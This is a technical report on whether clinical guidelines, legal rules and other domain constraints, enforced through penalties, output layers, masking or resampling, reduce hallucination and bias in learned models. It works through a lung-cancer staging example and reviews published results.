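# Do clinical guidelines and legal rules, enforced as constraints, reduce hallucination and bias in learned models?

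## What it means to enforce a rule on a learned model

A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs resemble the ones in the data. Medicine, law and public administration depend on written rules, such as a cancer-staging table, a prescribing guideline, a section of a tax code, or a ban on treating job applicants differently by sex. A domain constraint is a rule of this kind that a model's output is meant to satisfy. A neuro-symbolic system joins a neural network to explicit rules or to a logic program. Developers build such systems hoping that the rules will make the model state fewer falsehoods and treat people more evenly.

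Most of the testing happens in medicine and law, because both fields have written rules, an authority that issues them, and people who suffer when a decision departs from them. In *Neurosymbolic AI in Medicine*, Jiménez-Ruiz, Alam and colleagues (2026) worry that skewed training data leads to unequal or unsafe outcomes across patient groups, that predictions become unreliable outside the settings where they were validated, and that nobody can certify a purely neural system for critical use. Much the same worries apply to a model that assesses tax or benefits.

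### A lung-cancer record

Doctors describe the extent of a lung cancer with three codes. T covers the size and local invasion of the tumour, N the spread to nearby lymph nodes, and M the presence of distant metastases. A published table converts the codes into a stage group from I to IV, which helps doctors decide whether to operate. Challa, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Neuro-Symbolic Quality Assurance for Synthetic Oncology Data Generation*, call the conversion a "fixed lookup", so a computer can check it without any other information about the patient. For example, it can flag a record that pairs M1 with any stage other than IV as a contradiction.

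*Implementation of the 9th TNM for lung cancer* (Argentieri, Valsecchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 65-year-old man with a 3 cm tumour in the right lung and cancer in a single group of lymph nodes below the fork of the windpipe. His codes are T1c N2a M0, which is Stage IIB under the ninth edition of the staging table, in force since January 2025. Suppose a model reads his notes and fills in a record.

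| What the model writes | Fits the table? | Fits the patient? |
|---|---|---|
| T1c N2a M0, Stage IIB | Yes | Yes |
| T1c N2a M0, Stage IIIA | No | Codes right, stage wrong |
| T1c N0 M0, Stage IA3 | Yes | No: the diseased nodes are missing |
| T1c N0 M0, Stage IIB | No | Stage right, node code wrong |

The record ending in IA3 is consistent and would pass any check against the table, but it describes a much healthier man than the patient. Challa and colleagues give a similar example, a record coded T2 N0 M0 for a patient with cancer in the nodes of the central chest, and call it "clinically impossible". The table has a stage for T2 N0 M0, so the error shows up only when someone compares the codes with the notes.

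### From an input to probabilities

A classifier computes a number between 0 and 1 for each possible label and assigns the label if the number exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) uses a collection of driving videos with 41 labels and 243 logical rules about which labels can occur together, such as the rule that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Six types of network trained on the videos broke at least one rule in at least 89% of their predictions, whatever the threshold. One model labelled a light red in one frame and both red and green in the next.

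The models break the rules because the training objective rewards a close match on each label and contains no term for the rule that connects them. Constante Flores, Chen and Li (2025) write in *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* that standard architectures lack a built-in mechanism for enforcing constraints. The training data do not explain the violations. According to *Spatiotemporal Event Graphs for Dynamic Scene Understanding* (2023), the dataset's creators verified every rule against every labelled object. Giunchiglia and colleagues do mention some labels that broke the rules, such as a vehicle marked as both approaching and receding, but the models' violations went far beyond copying a few bad labels.

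A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it and repeats. The formula never yields exactly zero, so after "T1c N2a M0, Stage" both "IIIA" and "banana" have some probability. Training makes such continuations unlikely but does not remove them.

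Clean data would not cure this either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, imagine using a language model as a judge that sorts statements into valid and invalid by the probability it gives them. They prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements the model might produce, and δ measures how badly its probabilities are calibrated. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, wrong statements vastly outnumber right ones and δ is small after the first stage of training, so a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even though every sentence it learned from was true.

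The later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), contrasts one-off details, where errors are unavoidable, with recurring regularities such as grammar, where they are not. A staging table that textbooks repeat seems closer to a regularity, while the condition of one patient's lymph nodes seems closer to a one-off detail, except that the model can read about it in the notes. If that is right, a large language model will often learn the rule unaided, and its mistakes will concentrate in the facts the rule takes as given.

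### Breaking a rule, being wrong, and treating groups differently

The violation rate is the share of outputs that break at least one stated rule. *Beyond the convexity assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports it for five models that generate artificial data tables, each trained on five datasets. In 13 of the 25 combinations, more than half of the generated rows broke a rule, and on a dataset of house prices every row did. *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues, 2024) reports rates above 95% for four of five models on patient data, where one rule was that a patient's maximum haemoglobin must exceed the minimum. These are small, specialized generators, so the figures don't indicate how often current language models break rules. They do show that a network trained on data that follow a rule may learn little of it.

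A model that breaks a rule less often than others can still make less accurate predictions. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained four kinds of model to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk over a longer period cannot be smaller than the risk over a shorter one. Two of the model types, one of them a neural network, broke that rule for over 99% of patients, while logistic regression and random forests (a method that averages many decision trees) broke it for around 20%. Random forests broke it least often but also predicted worst, judged by how well they ranked patients by five-year risk.

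In this report, hallucination means output stated as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. Researchers often distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the material the model was given. For example, Kalai and colleagues report that one model, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. They define an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or the outside world, whereas Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define it as one that adds something the source does not contain, which may be true.

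Some authors define hallucination even more broadly. Alansari and Luqman include failures to follow instructions, such as writing a full paragraph when the user wanted one sentence. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) includes deviation from instructions, ethical violations and legal inaccuracies. Under such a broad definition, a developer who forces every answer into the required format will report fewer hallucinations without having removed any false statements.

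Bias is a systematic difference in decisions or errors between groups of people that the facts of their cases do not justify. For example, a model is biased if it overlooks diseased lymph nodes in 5% of men and 15% of women whose notes are equally clear, even if every record fits the staging table. If women at some hospital reach a doctor later and therefore have more advanced cancers, a model that records higher stages for them is accurate, even if the delay is unfair. A fairness constraint requires some statistic of the decisions to be equal or nearly equal across groups. A staging table contains nothing about groups, so it can reduce bias only by removing errors that happen to fall more heavily on one of them.

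### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint rules out violating outputs altogether: the system cannot produce them, or will not accept them. A soft constraint makes violations less likely. Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, write the hard version as

p(y) = q(y) · c(y) / Z

Here q(y) is the probability the network assigns to a combination of labels y. In the simplest case, c(y) is 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. Z rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add to one.

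In an invented example, a classifier gives 60% to M1 and, separately, 45% to Stage IV. If the two are treated as independent, the most likely pair is M1 with a lower stage (0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33), which the staging table forbids. The table allows only two pairs, M1 with Stage IV (0.27) and M0 with a lower stage (0.22). Dividing each by their sum, 0.49, gives 55% and 45%, so the constrained system outputs M1, Stage IV. The soft version leaves the output step unchanged, so the network can still return the forbidden pair in use. It instead adds a penalty during training, −log 0.49 or about 0.71, which shrinks as the allowed pairs gain probability.

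If the patient has no metastases, the model without the constraint had the M code wrong but correctly put the stage below IV. The hard constraint makes the two fields consistent, as intended, but now both are wrong.

A bad rule also does more harm when it is enforced as a hard constraint. As Bortolotti and colleagues point out, if a formula mistakenly excludes a valid answer, a hard layer can never return that answer, while a soft penalty only makes it less likely. A hard layer built on the eighth edition of the staging table, which puts the 65-year-old man in Stage IIIA, could not output IIB for him.

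### Five points at which a rule can act

Training is the earliest stage at which developers can enforce a rule. They can penalize violations, but this is a soft constraint, and Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026) note in *HardNet++* that it doesn't guarantee compliance once the model is in use. Developers can instead train the network together with a final layer that permits only compliant outputs, as Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) do in *CAffNet* for linear equality and inequality constraints. This makes the constraint hard, and the network adapts to the layer as it learns.

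With a language model, software can also enforce the rule as each token is chosen. Constrained decoding blocks every next token that would break the rule, so after "T1c N2a M0, Stage" the model can only write "IIB". Any rule that the software can check against the text written so far becomes a hard constraint, but this doesn't ensure that "N2a" was correct.

The easiest method is to put the rule in the prompt. *SIFTING* (2026) does this for lung tumours, listing the size limits for each T code in ordinary language and then asking the model for a stage based on those rules and its own knowledge. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds the relevant passages of a guideline or statute and inserts them into the prompt. Both methods are soft constraints, because the added text changes the probabilities of the model's outputs but the model can still produce one that breaks the rule.

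Rules can be checked against a model's finished output. *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026) applies nine consistency rules to models' answers, one of which flags a report coded as having no nodal disease but with a positive count of diseased nodes. Used this way, the rules measure contradictions. They become a hard constraint when the system withholds or repairs answers that fail, and someone then has to decide what happens to the rejected cases.

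In the last option, a solver, rather than the model, applies the rule. A solver is a program that derives what follows from formal rules and facts. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), a language model extracts facts from the patient's record, a rule program works out the stage and the guideline's decision, and the language model writes an answer within that decision. Only the middle step is guaranteed to follow the rules. If the model misreads the record, the program correctly computes a stage from the wrong facts. The extraction prompt lets the model enter "unknown" for some facts, such as the tumour's tissue type, so that a missing fact is not silently replaced with a default value.

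### The kinds of rule in guidelines and statutes

Rules differ in how easily a programmer can turn them into constraints, and a single document usually contains several kinds of rules. The lung-cancer staging rules and the United States Internal Revenue Code are useful to compare.

- **Definitions** fix what a term covers. N2a means disease in a single group of nodes in the central chest on the tumour's side or below the fork of the windpipe. Section 152 of the tax code defines "dependent".
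- **Thresholds** draw a line on a scale. A tumour of more than 2 cm and up to 3 cm is T1c, unless it has features that place it higher. A child can qualify as a dependent if under 19 at the end of the year, or under 24 if a student.
- **Prohibitions** exclude something. The *SIFTING* prompt bars the model from counting an invasion that the report describes only as possible. Section 162 bars the deduction of illegal bribes.
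- **Defaults with exceptions** hold until another fact displaces them. Size normally sets the T code, but a 2 cm tumour that has grown into the chest wall is T3. Where several descriptors apply, doctors take the highest, according to *Clinical TNM Lung Cancer Staging*. Section 262 disallows personal and family expenses except where the code expressly provides otherwise.
- **Open-ended standards** leave the decision to judgment. Argentieri and colleagues say that doctors should confirm suspicious nodes with a tissue sample "when possible". Section 162 allows a business to deduct a "reasonable" allowance for salaries.

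It also matters why a rule is true. The staging table is true by convention. T1c N2a M0 is Stage IIB because a committee decided so, and no patient can be a counterexample. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues offer a different kind of rule, that an enlarged heart together with an obscured diaphragm on a chest X-ray indicates fluid around the lungs. This is a good clue, but pneumonia can also hide the diaphragm, sometimes in a patient with an enlarged heart, and a hard version of the rule would then force a wrong diagnosis. A rule is safe to make hard without exceptions only if it is sound, meaning that it never excludes the correct answer.

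Definitions, thresholds, prohibitions and listed exceptions translate fairly directly into conditions on recorded facts, though the facts may be difficult to get. A word like "reasonable" doesn't translate as directly, so whoever builds the system has to choose a number, leave the question to the model, or send the case to a person, and the statute doesn't specify which.

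## How much error a rule can remove

Suppose a model fills in 100 lung-cancer records and gets 30 wrong. Of those, 18 contradict the staging table, so a check against the table can catch them. The other 12 are consistent with the table, like the record that leaves out the diseased nodes and ends in Stage IA3, so the check can't catch them. Coverage is the share of wrong outputs that break at least one rule, which here is 18 of 30, or 60%.

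The benefit depends on what the system does with a rejected record. If it withholds the 18 rejected records and passes them to a person, the result is 70 right, 12 wrong and 18 abstentions. The system outputs fewer errors, although the model itself is no more accurate.

The system can also resample, which means asking the model for a new record each time one fails, until one passes. Of the replacements for the 18, 70% are right, 12% are wrong but pass, and 18% fail and go round again. If a is the share of right outputs and v the share that the rule removes, all of them wrong, the final accuracy is

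a + va + v²a + … = a / (1 − v)

With these numbers, enforcing the rule raises accuracy from 70% to 0.70 / 0.82, or 85.4%. The violation rate falls from 18% to zero, but the error rate falls only by about half, from 30% to 14.6%. The gain depends on how often the model breaks the rule. If only 2 of the 30 wrong records had contradicted the table, accuracy would have risen to just 71.4%.

A few retries capture most of the gain. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) derives an exact formula for a system that draws N answers and submits one that passes an imperfect check. For a sound rule it reduces to a/(1 − v) × (1 − v^N), which gives 82.6% with two draws and 84.9% with three. More draws add almost nothing, because the remaining errors pass the check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the same point about software tests, where extra computing power can't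 separate right answers from wrong ones that the test accepts.

### When the rule forbids the right answer

If a hospital's software still has the eighth edition of the staging table, which puts the 65-year-old man in Stage IIIA instead of IIB, it will reject every correct record the model writes for him. Let u be the share of cases in which the rule forbids the right answer. Accuracy is zero in those cases and a/(1 − v) in the others, so overall it is

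(1 − u) · a / (1 − v)

This is higher than a only if u is smaller than v, which means the share of cases where the rule forbids the right answer must be smaller than the share of outputs it rightly removes in other cases. The table below gives accuracy after resampling for the model above and for an invented stronger one.

| Cases where the rule forbids the right answer (u) | Weaker model: 70% right, v = 18% | Stronger model: 95% right, v = 2% |
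|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85.4% | 96.9% |
| 2% | 83.7% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 81.1% | 92.1% |
| 18% | 70.0% | 79.5% |

A rule that is wrong for 5% of patients is well worth enforcing on the weaker model, but it makes the stronger one worse. Better models usually break rules less often, so v, the rate of violations, shrinks. The share of patients for whom the rule is wrong, u, stays the same because it depends only on the rule and the patients. A hard constraint that reduced errors in one generation of models may therefore add errors in the next.

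The condition also applies to each group of patients separately. Suppose the rule is wrong for 40% of the patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the total, and right for everyone else. Overall, u is 4% and the weaker model's accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, but within the group its accuracy falls from 70% to 51%.

Developers can't calculate u or v from a log of rejections. A rule that rejects correct records produces more rejections, so it looks more useful than it is. To tell justified rejections from mistaken ones, someone has to establish the right answer for a sample of cases.

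The calculation counts u by case because a fixed rule makes the same mistake about the same patient every time. If a check rejected right answers at random, a right answer could get through on a later draw, and enforcement would help as long as the check rejected wrong answers more often than right ones. In the 70/18/12 example, it could reject almost 60% of right answers and still help. There is some evidence that real checks repeat their mistakes on the same cases. *VerifierBench* (2026) examines checking programs that language models wrote for various tasks. Programs that rejected every output for their task, right or wrong, accounted for 87.9–96.0% of the wrongful rejections. A system with such a check returns nothing, so somebody is likely to notice. The outdated staging table is more dangerous, because the system keeps asking until the model writes "Stage IIIA" and then accepts it.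 Withholding would have sent the man's correct record to a person, who might have spotted the problem.

The same reasoning applies to any kind of check. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines "verifier gain" as the accuracy of the answers a check accepts minus the accuracy of all answers. The paper compares this measure with the results of actual resampling for 144 pairs of models, one answering and the other checking. Verifier gain predicted the results better with ten attempts than with three, as expected for a formula that assumes unlimited retries. Models gained least from checking their own answers, partly because they were more likely to accept solutions that resembled their own reasoning, a bias that a staging table doesn't have.

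### When some cases are harder than others

These resampling figures all assume that the model is equally likely to succeed on every case. Iyengar shows that this assumption can be far off. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce at least one right answer 96% of the time. The success rates measured for each problem give 61% instead, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

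In the example of 100 records, the model might always get 70 of the patients right and the other 30 wrong, because their notes use an abbreviation it misunderstands. Resampling then replaces each contradictory record with a wrong one that fits the table. Accuracy stays at 70%, and the errors become harder to find. At the other extreme, the 18 violations might all be occasional slips on patients the model otherwise always gets right. Resampling then corrects all 18, and accuracy rises to 88%. With a sound rule, the result always lies between a and a + v, here 70% and 88%. If every patient had the same odds of a correct record, it would be 85.4%. Iyengar's data suggest that persistent failures are common, which would put the accuracy of many real systems below what the formula gives.

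Withholding does not depend on this assumption. Whether the errors are slips or persistent misreadings, it gives 70 right, 12 wrong and 18 abstentions.

### Blocking tokens instead of rejecting outputs

Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break the rule as the model generates them, so the system never has a complete output to reject. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that this blocking, also called masking, cannot make the right answer less likely if the rule is sound and the prompt, the expected format and the model's preceding reasoning stay the same.

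The proof is short. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. At step t, the software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the others by Z_t, the total probability of the allowed tokens, so that they add up to one again. Z_t can't be more than 1, and the proof assumes it is above 0, since otherwise the model would have nothing to write. If the rule is sound, the software never blocks a token of the right answer, so all that happens to those tokens is division by numbers no greater than 1:

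P(right answer, with masking) = P(right answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) ≥ P(right answer)

The Z values are those at each step of the right answer. If the software blocks even one token that the model might have written at any of these steps, the probability of the right answer goes up.

In an invented example, the model has read the 65-year-old man's notes and written "T1c", and must still choose an N code and a stage. It writes N2a, the correct code, with probability 70% and N0 with probability 30%. After N2a, it writes the matching stage, IIB, 80% of the time. After N0, it writes the matching stage, IA3, only 20% of the time, because the notes still point to more advanced disease. The staging table allows both N codes, so the software blocks nothing at the first choice. At the second, it allows only the matching stage. The probability of the correct record therefore rises from 0.70 × 0.80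 = 56% to 0.56 / 0.80 = 70%, consistent with the proof.

Resampling whole records does much better in this example.

| Record | Model alone | Tokens blocked | Whole records resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2a, Stage IIB (right) | 56% | 70% | 90% |
| N0, Stage IA3 (wrong, fits the table) | 6% | 30% | 10% |
| Contradictory records | 38% | 0% | 0% |

When the model misreads the nodes, it usually then writes a stage that contradicts the misreading. Resampling discards the record and has the model read the nodes again. Masking keeps the wrong node code and forces the stage to agree with it. Masking therefore makes wrong records that fit the table five times as common, and no later check against the table can find them.

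Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, explain the difference in general terms. Discarding every complete output that breaks the rule leaves the model's own probabilities, rescaled over the outputs that comply. This is called conditioning on the rule. To get the same result one token at a time, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that the model, left unconstrained after that token, would produce a compliant output. In the example, the chances are 80% after N2a and 20% after N0, but masking treats both as 100%, as it does any chance above zero.

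For long outputs nobody can compute these chances exactly, because they depend on every possible continuation. Resampling avoids the calculation but is very slow if the model rarely complies. Park and colleagues' proposed algorithm starts with ordinary masking and, after each sample, lowers its estimate for paths found to lead mostly to forbidden outputs. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, train a small model to estimate the chances instead.

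Masking is sometimes the better of the two. Özgü and colleagues use the example of five-digit binary strings, where the rule allows 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. If the model has no preference, each of the 17 should have a probability of 1/17. Masking picks the first digit by a fair coin toss, and a 0 then forces the rest, so 00000 comes up half the time. This distortion would happen to help if 00000 were the right answer. Park and colleagues found that either method could do better when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote short programs, with 2,000 samples per problem. On one problem, their algorithm produced a correct program 1,588 times and masking did so 12 times. On another, which asked for a function that turns a name into initials, their algorithm was correct 69 times and masking 363 times.

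When a question has many right answers, as a request for a treatment summary does, a rule can allow some of them and still lower the total probability of being right. In one of their examples, they asked a model for a binary string ending in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. When they enforced the five-digit rule by masking, the figure fell to 30%. The rule forbids most of the right answers, including every string of another length and every string that starts with 0 and ends with 1. This result does not contradict the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, which assumes a single right answer that the rule allows.

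The proof also covers only rules that restrict the final answer. If a rule restricts the reasoning before it, Nguyen and colleagues show that accuracy can rise or fall, depending on whether the rule removes more good lines of reasoning than bad ones. The result is still useful within its limits, and their experiments on eleven open models mostly agree with it.

### Coverage where a computer can check every fact

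To measure coverage, researchers need to know which outputs are wrong and whether a rule could have exposed them. Code is a good place to measure this. Programmers rely on libraries, or packages, which are published collections of ready-made functions, and a program fails if it calls a function the library doesn't contain. Language models regularly invent both functions and packages. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models in *We Have a Package for You!* and found that on average at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models, and 21.7% of those named by open ones, did not exist. Looking up each name in the public registry would catch these, unless an attacker has since registered a malicious package under the invented name.

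Invented functions and parameters are harder to catch. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) studied them in programs that six models, including Claude 3, GPT-4 and three small open models, wrote for three sets of programming problems. It counted a hallucination when a program failed because of a missing attribute, a failed import, a missing module or a type error (which includes using parameters that don't exist). The abstract reports hallucinations in 8.1–40% of responses, but the body of the paper gives that range as a share of errors, which fits its tables better. For the three small models, the paper also reports hallucinations in 5.4–22.2% of all responses.

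They then ran static analysis tools, which inspect a program without executing it. The best of these, Pyright, flagged 14% to 85% of the programs with invented features, depending on the model and the problem set. To find out how much such tools could improve, the researchers manually reviewed about 200 of these failures from each problem set and judged whether any static method could plausibly have caught them.

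| Problem set | Flagged by a static tool | Flagged for the right reason | Catchable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| Odex | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column gives the ceiling as a share of failures caused by invented features, not of all errors. On DS-1000, such features made up 8.1% of GPT-4's errors, so catching 77% of them would deal with about 6% of its errors, although the same tools also find other kinds of mistakes. Pyright could reach 85% when the ceiling is 77% because, as the middle column shows, a program counted as flagged even if the warning was about something else.

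Some failures depend on the data. For example, a tool can detect that a variable holds a table but not that filtering will leave the table empty. Other failures are partly due to the test. In Odex and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the sampled failures came from problems that didn't clearly specify the kind of input or output required. Rules might be able to remove a larger share of errors if the problems were better written.

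The tools also raised many false alarms. When Pyright flagged a BigCodeBench program written by Claude 3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, the program contained an error only 28–34% of the time. A developer who withheld every flagged program would mostly withhold working ones.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues also built a grammar from the libraries' documentation and used it to block tokens as the three small models wrote code. The documentation was incomplete, so the grammar forbade some valid code. Invented features became less common in six of nine comparisons, but the share of programs that passed their tests also fell in six of the nine. Qwen3 8B, the strongest of the three models, did worse with the grammar on all three problem sets. On Odex, its rate of invented features fell from 6% to 4.4%, while its share of correct programs fell from 33.2% to 28.3%. This is expected when u is larger than v, though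 the researchers suggest that some of the loss came from the models giving little probability to valid alternatives, a problem that masking can make worse.

### Why guidelines and statutes should cover less

Complete documentation for a library lists everything a program may call, so a tool can catch an invented function by checking it against the list. A staging table doesn't contain the facts about a patient, and a tax statute doesn't record whether a taxpayer's child was a student last year. Checking a model's output against either rule can catch a misread fact only if the model also writes something inconsistent with that misreading.

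Open-ended standards lower coverage further. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that words like "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to formalize by design, because they leave room for context and changing norms. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of law. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) cites a German provision that depends on "justified substantial doubts" and concludes that a program cannot encode that judgment.

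Clinical guidelines also have gaps, so a treatment plan can follow every written threshold and still be wrong for the patient. *Clinical practice guidelines* notes that clear evidence supports only some guideline recommendations, and that expert opinion and patients' preferences matter more for the rest. *Divergent Blood Pressure Thresholds in Hypertensive Disorders of Pregnancy* compares national guidelines on a hypothetical patient and acknowledges that real decisions also involve clinical judgment and circumstances that the comparison leaves out.

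Coverage also depends on the model. Large language models probably learn widely published rules and make most of their errors on the facts of the individual case. If so, the errors a rule can catch will be the first to disappear as models improve. Suppose only 6 of the 30 wrong records contradicted the table, a coverage of 20%. Resampling would then raise accuracy from 70% to 74.5% at equal odds, and the rule would do more harm than good if it forbade the right answer for more than 6% of patients.

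## Rules built into training and the output layer

Training reduces a network's loss, a measure of how far its outputs are from the labels in the data. A rule can be enforced by adding a penalty to the loss for breaking it, or by giving the network a final layer that permits only compliant outputs. Both methods affect what the network learns, whereas resampling and masking leave the model unchanged.

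### A penalty and a layer built from the same sum

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced a penalty called semantic loss. Suppose a classifier must give an image exactly one of three labels, and computes probabilities of 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. The numbers don't add up to one because the network computes each separately. If the labels are treated as independent, there are three ways to satisfy the rule:

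- A alone: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.336
- B alone: 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.096
- C alone: 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.056

The total is 0.488, the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rule. The other 0.512 consists of 0.224 for no label at all and 0.288 for two or three labels at once. Semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the total, −log 0.488, or about 0.72. For any rule, with pᵢ the probability of label i, the formula is

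semantic loss = −log Σ (Π pᵢ over the labels that are true × Π (1 − pᵢ) over the labels that are false)

where the sum runs over every combination of labels that satisfies the rule. Developers multiply this by a weight and add it to the ordinary loss.

The formula does not depend on which label is correct. In the example, the total rises if A's probability goes up or if B's or C's goes down, so the penalty pushes the network further towards A, the label it already rates most probable. If the image shows C, the ordinary loss has to counteract this push. A network that gives 98% to a wrong label and 1% to each of the others has a semantic loss of only 0.04.

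Semantic loss is most useful when many training images have no label and the network's initial predictions are mostly right. Xu and colleagues trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with 100 labelled images and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. Accuracy was 78.5% when the network learned from the labelled images alone and 98.4% when it also used the unlabelled ones through semantic loss. With every label available, accuracy was 99.34% without semantic loss and 99.36% with it. They also tried a simpler term that rewards confident predictions but contains no logic, which reached 96.3% with 100 labels. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from rewarding confident predictions, and only a little from the rule itself.

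Longer rules are harder to compute with because each label can double the number of combinations to add up. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, describe the usual remedy, which is to translate the rule once into a circuit of additions and multiplications that shares repeated parts of the sum. Computing the loss then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. In the worst case the circuit is exponentially large, but they say that rules in practice usually have enough repeated structure to keep it manageable.

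A semantic probabilistic layer makes the constraint hard by rescaling with the same sum, as shown earlier for M1 and Stage IV. Dividing the probabilities of the three permitted combinations by 0.488 gives 0.69 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.11 for C. The model trains with the layer in place. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the layer gives to the correct label, so the loss is 0.37 if A is correct and 2.16 if C is correct.

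The layer also removes the 22.4% probability that the network had given to no label applying. That probability may have meant that the image was unclear or showed something else. A developer who wants the system to abstain in such cases has to write "none of these" into the rule as a permitted answer.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. Dickens, Pryor and colleagues (2024), in *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems*, explain that the system treats the network's outputs as degrees of truth and combines them into an overall level of satisfaction. Training raises that level. Suppose a network gives 0.6 to a red light and 0.5 to a green one, and the rule is that they can't both be on. One version of fuzzy logic multiplies the two, so "red and green" is 0.3 true and the rule is 0.7 true. Another takes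 the smaller number, which makes the rule 0.5 true. Łukasiewicz logic adds the two and subtracts one, which makes the rule 0.9 true. Fuzzy methods avoid the large sum, but the result can depend on how the rule is written. In the multiplying version, a statement that is 0.5 true becomes 0.75 true when written twice with "or" in between, though its meaning hasn't changed. Semantic loss avoids this problem because it is always equal for logically equivalent formulas. Researchers have also used Logic Tensor Networks to impose fairness requirements.

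### What changes on driving scenes, X-rays and synthetic records

The driving videos with 41 labels and 243 rules come from *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022), which also tested ways of enforcing the rules. The rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations. Two of the rules require something to be present, such as at least one road user or traffic light in each box, so a network that assigns no labels breaks both. Some of the violation rates of around 90% and above, especially at strict thresholds, probably reflect missing labels more than contradictory ones.

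Training six types of network with three fuzzy penalties, each at several weights, did not significantly reduce rule violations. Accuracy improved slightly in most cases, measured on a scale of 0 to 100 by how well a network's scores rank correct detections above incorrect ones. The network that scored best without rules rose from 30.78 to 31.78 with the Łukasiewicz penalty.

They then used a solver to correct each finished prediction without changing the networks, which removed every violation. When the solver changed as few labels as possible, accuracy fell for all six networks. When it was set to favor changing labels on which the network was unreliable or had low confidence, accuracy rose by between 0 and 0.18 points. The changes are small partly because the accuracy measure depends on how labels are ranked, and the solver moved a corrected label's score only just across the threshold,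 which hardly affects the ranking. Combining penalty and correction gave the best results overall, with gains of 0.2 to 1.4 points over the networks without rules. These are the best of several settings for each network, so they probably overstate the benefit a little.

Bortolotti and colleagues published a broader comparison in October 2026, covering 18 tasks. For each task they trained three versions of a network: one without the rule, one with semantic loss and one with a semantic probabilistic layer. The table shows five of the tasks, using formulas that experts wrote. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the network finds, and runs from 0 to 1. The version with the semantic probabilistic layer had no violations on any task.

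| Task | F1: no rule | F1: semantic loss | F1: hard layer | Violations: no rule | Violations: semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving scenes (ROAD-R) | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 35% | 19% |
| Chest X-rays | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 9% | 2% |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 89% | 77% |
| Rankings of sushi | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 94% | 12% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 37% | 30% |

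Semantic loss with a correct formula changed F1 by no more than 0.02 on 16 of the 18 tasks. The exceptions were sudoku, which gained 0.11, and one version of a digit multiplication task, which gained 0.03. In both, the rules tie the labels together tightly, so once the network recognizes one digit, it can infer a good deal about the others. In the sushi task, the network has to predict how a person ranks four kinds of sushi from that person's ranking of six others. With the penalty, it almost always produced a valid ranking but was hardly any better at producing the right one. All these experiments used a single weight for the penalty, and a larger one might have removed more violations.

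In the clinical task, which uses chest X-rays, the labels are four findings (fracture, collapsed lung, cloudy lung tissue, and a nodule or mass) and a severity code that depends only on how many of them are present. The penalty removed most contradictions between the findings and the code without improving F1. The hard layer removed all of them, but its F1 was 0.03 lower, a difference not much larger than the variation between training runs. These results are what one would expect from a rule that, like a staging table, contains no facts about the patient.

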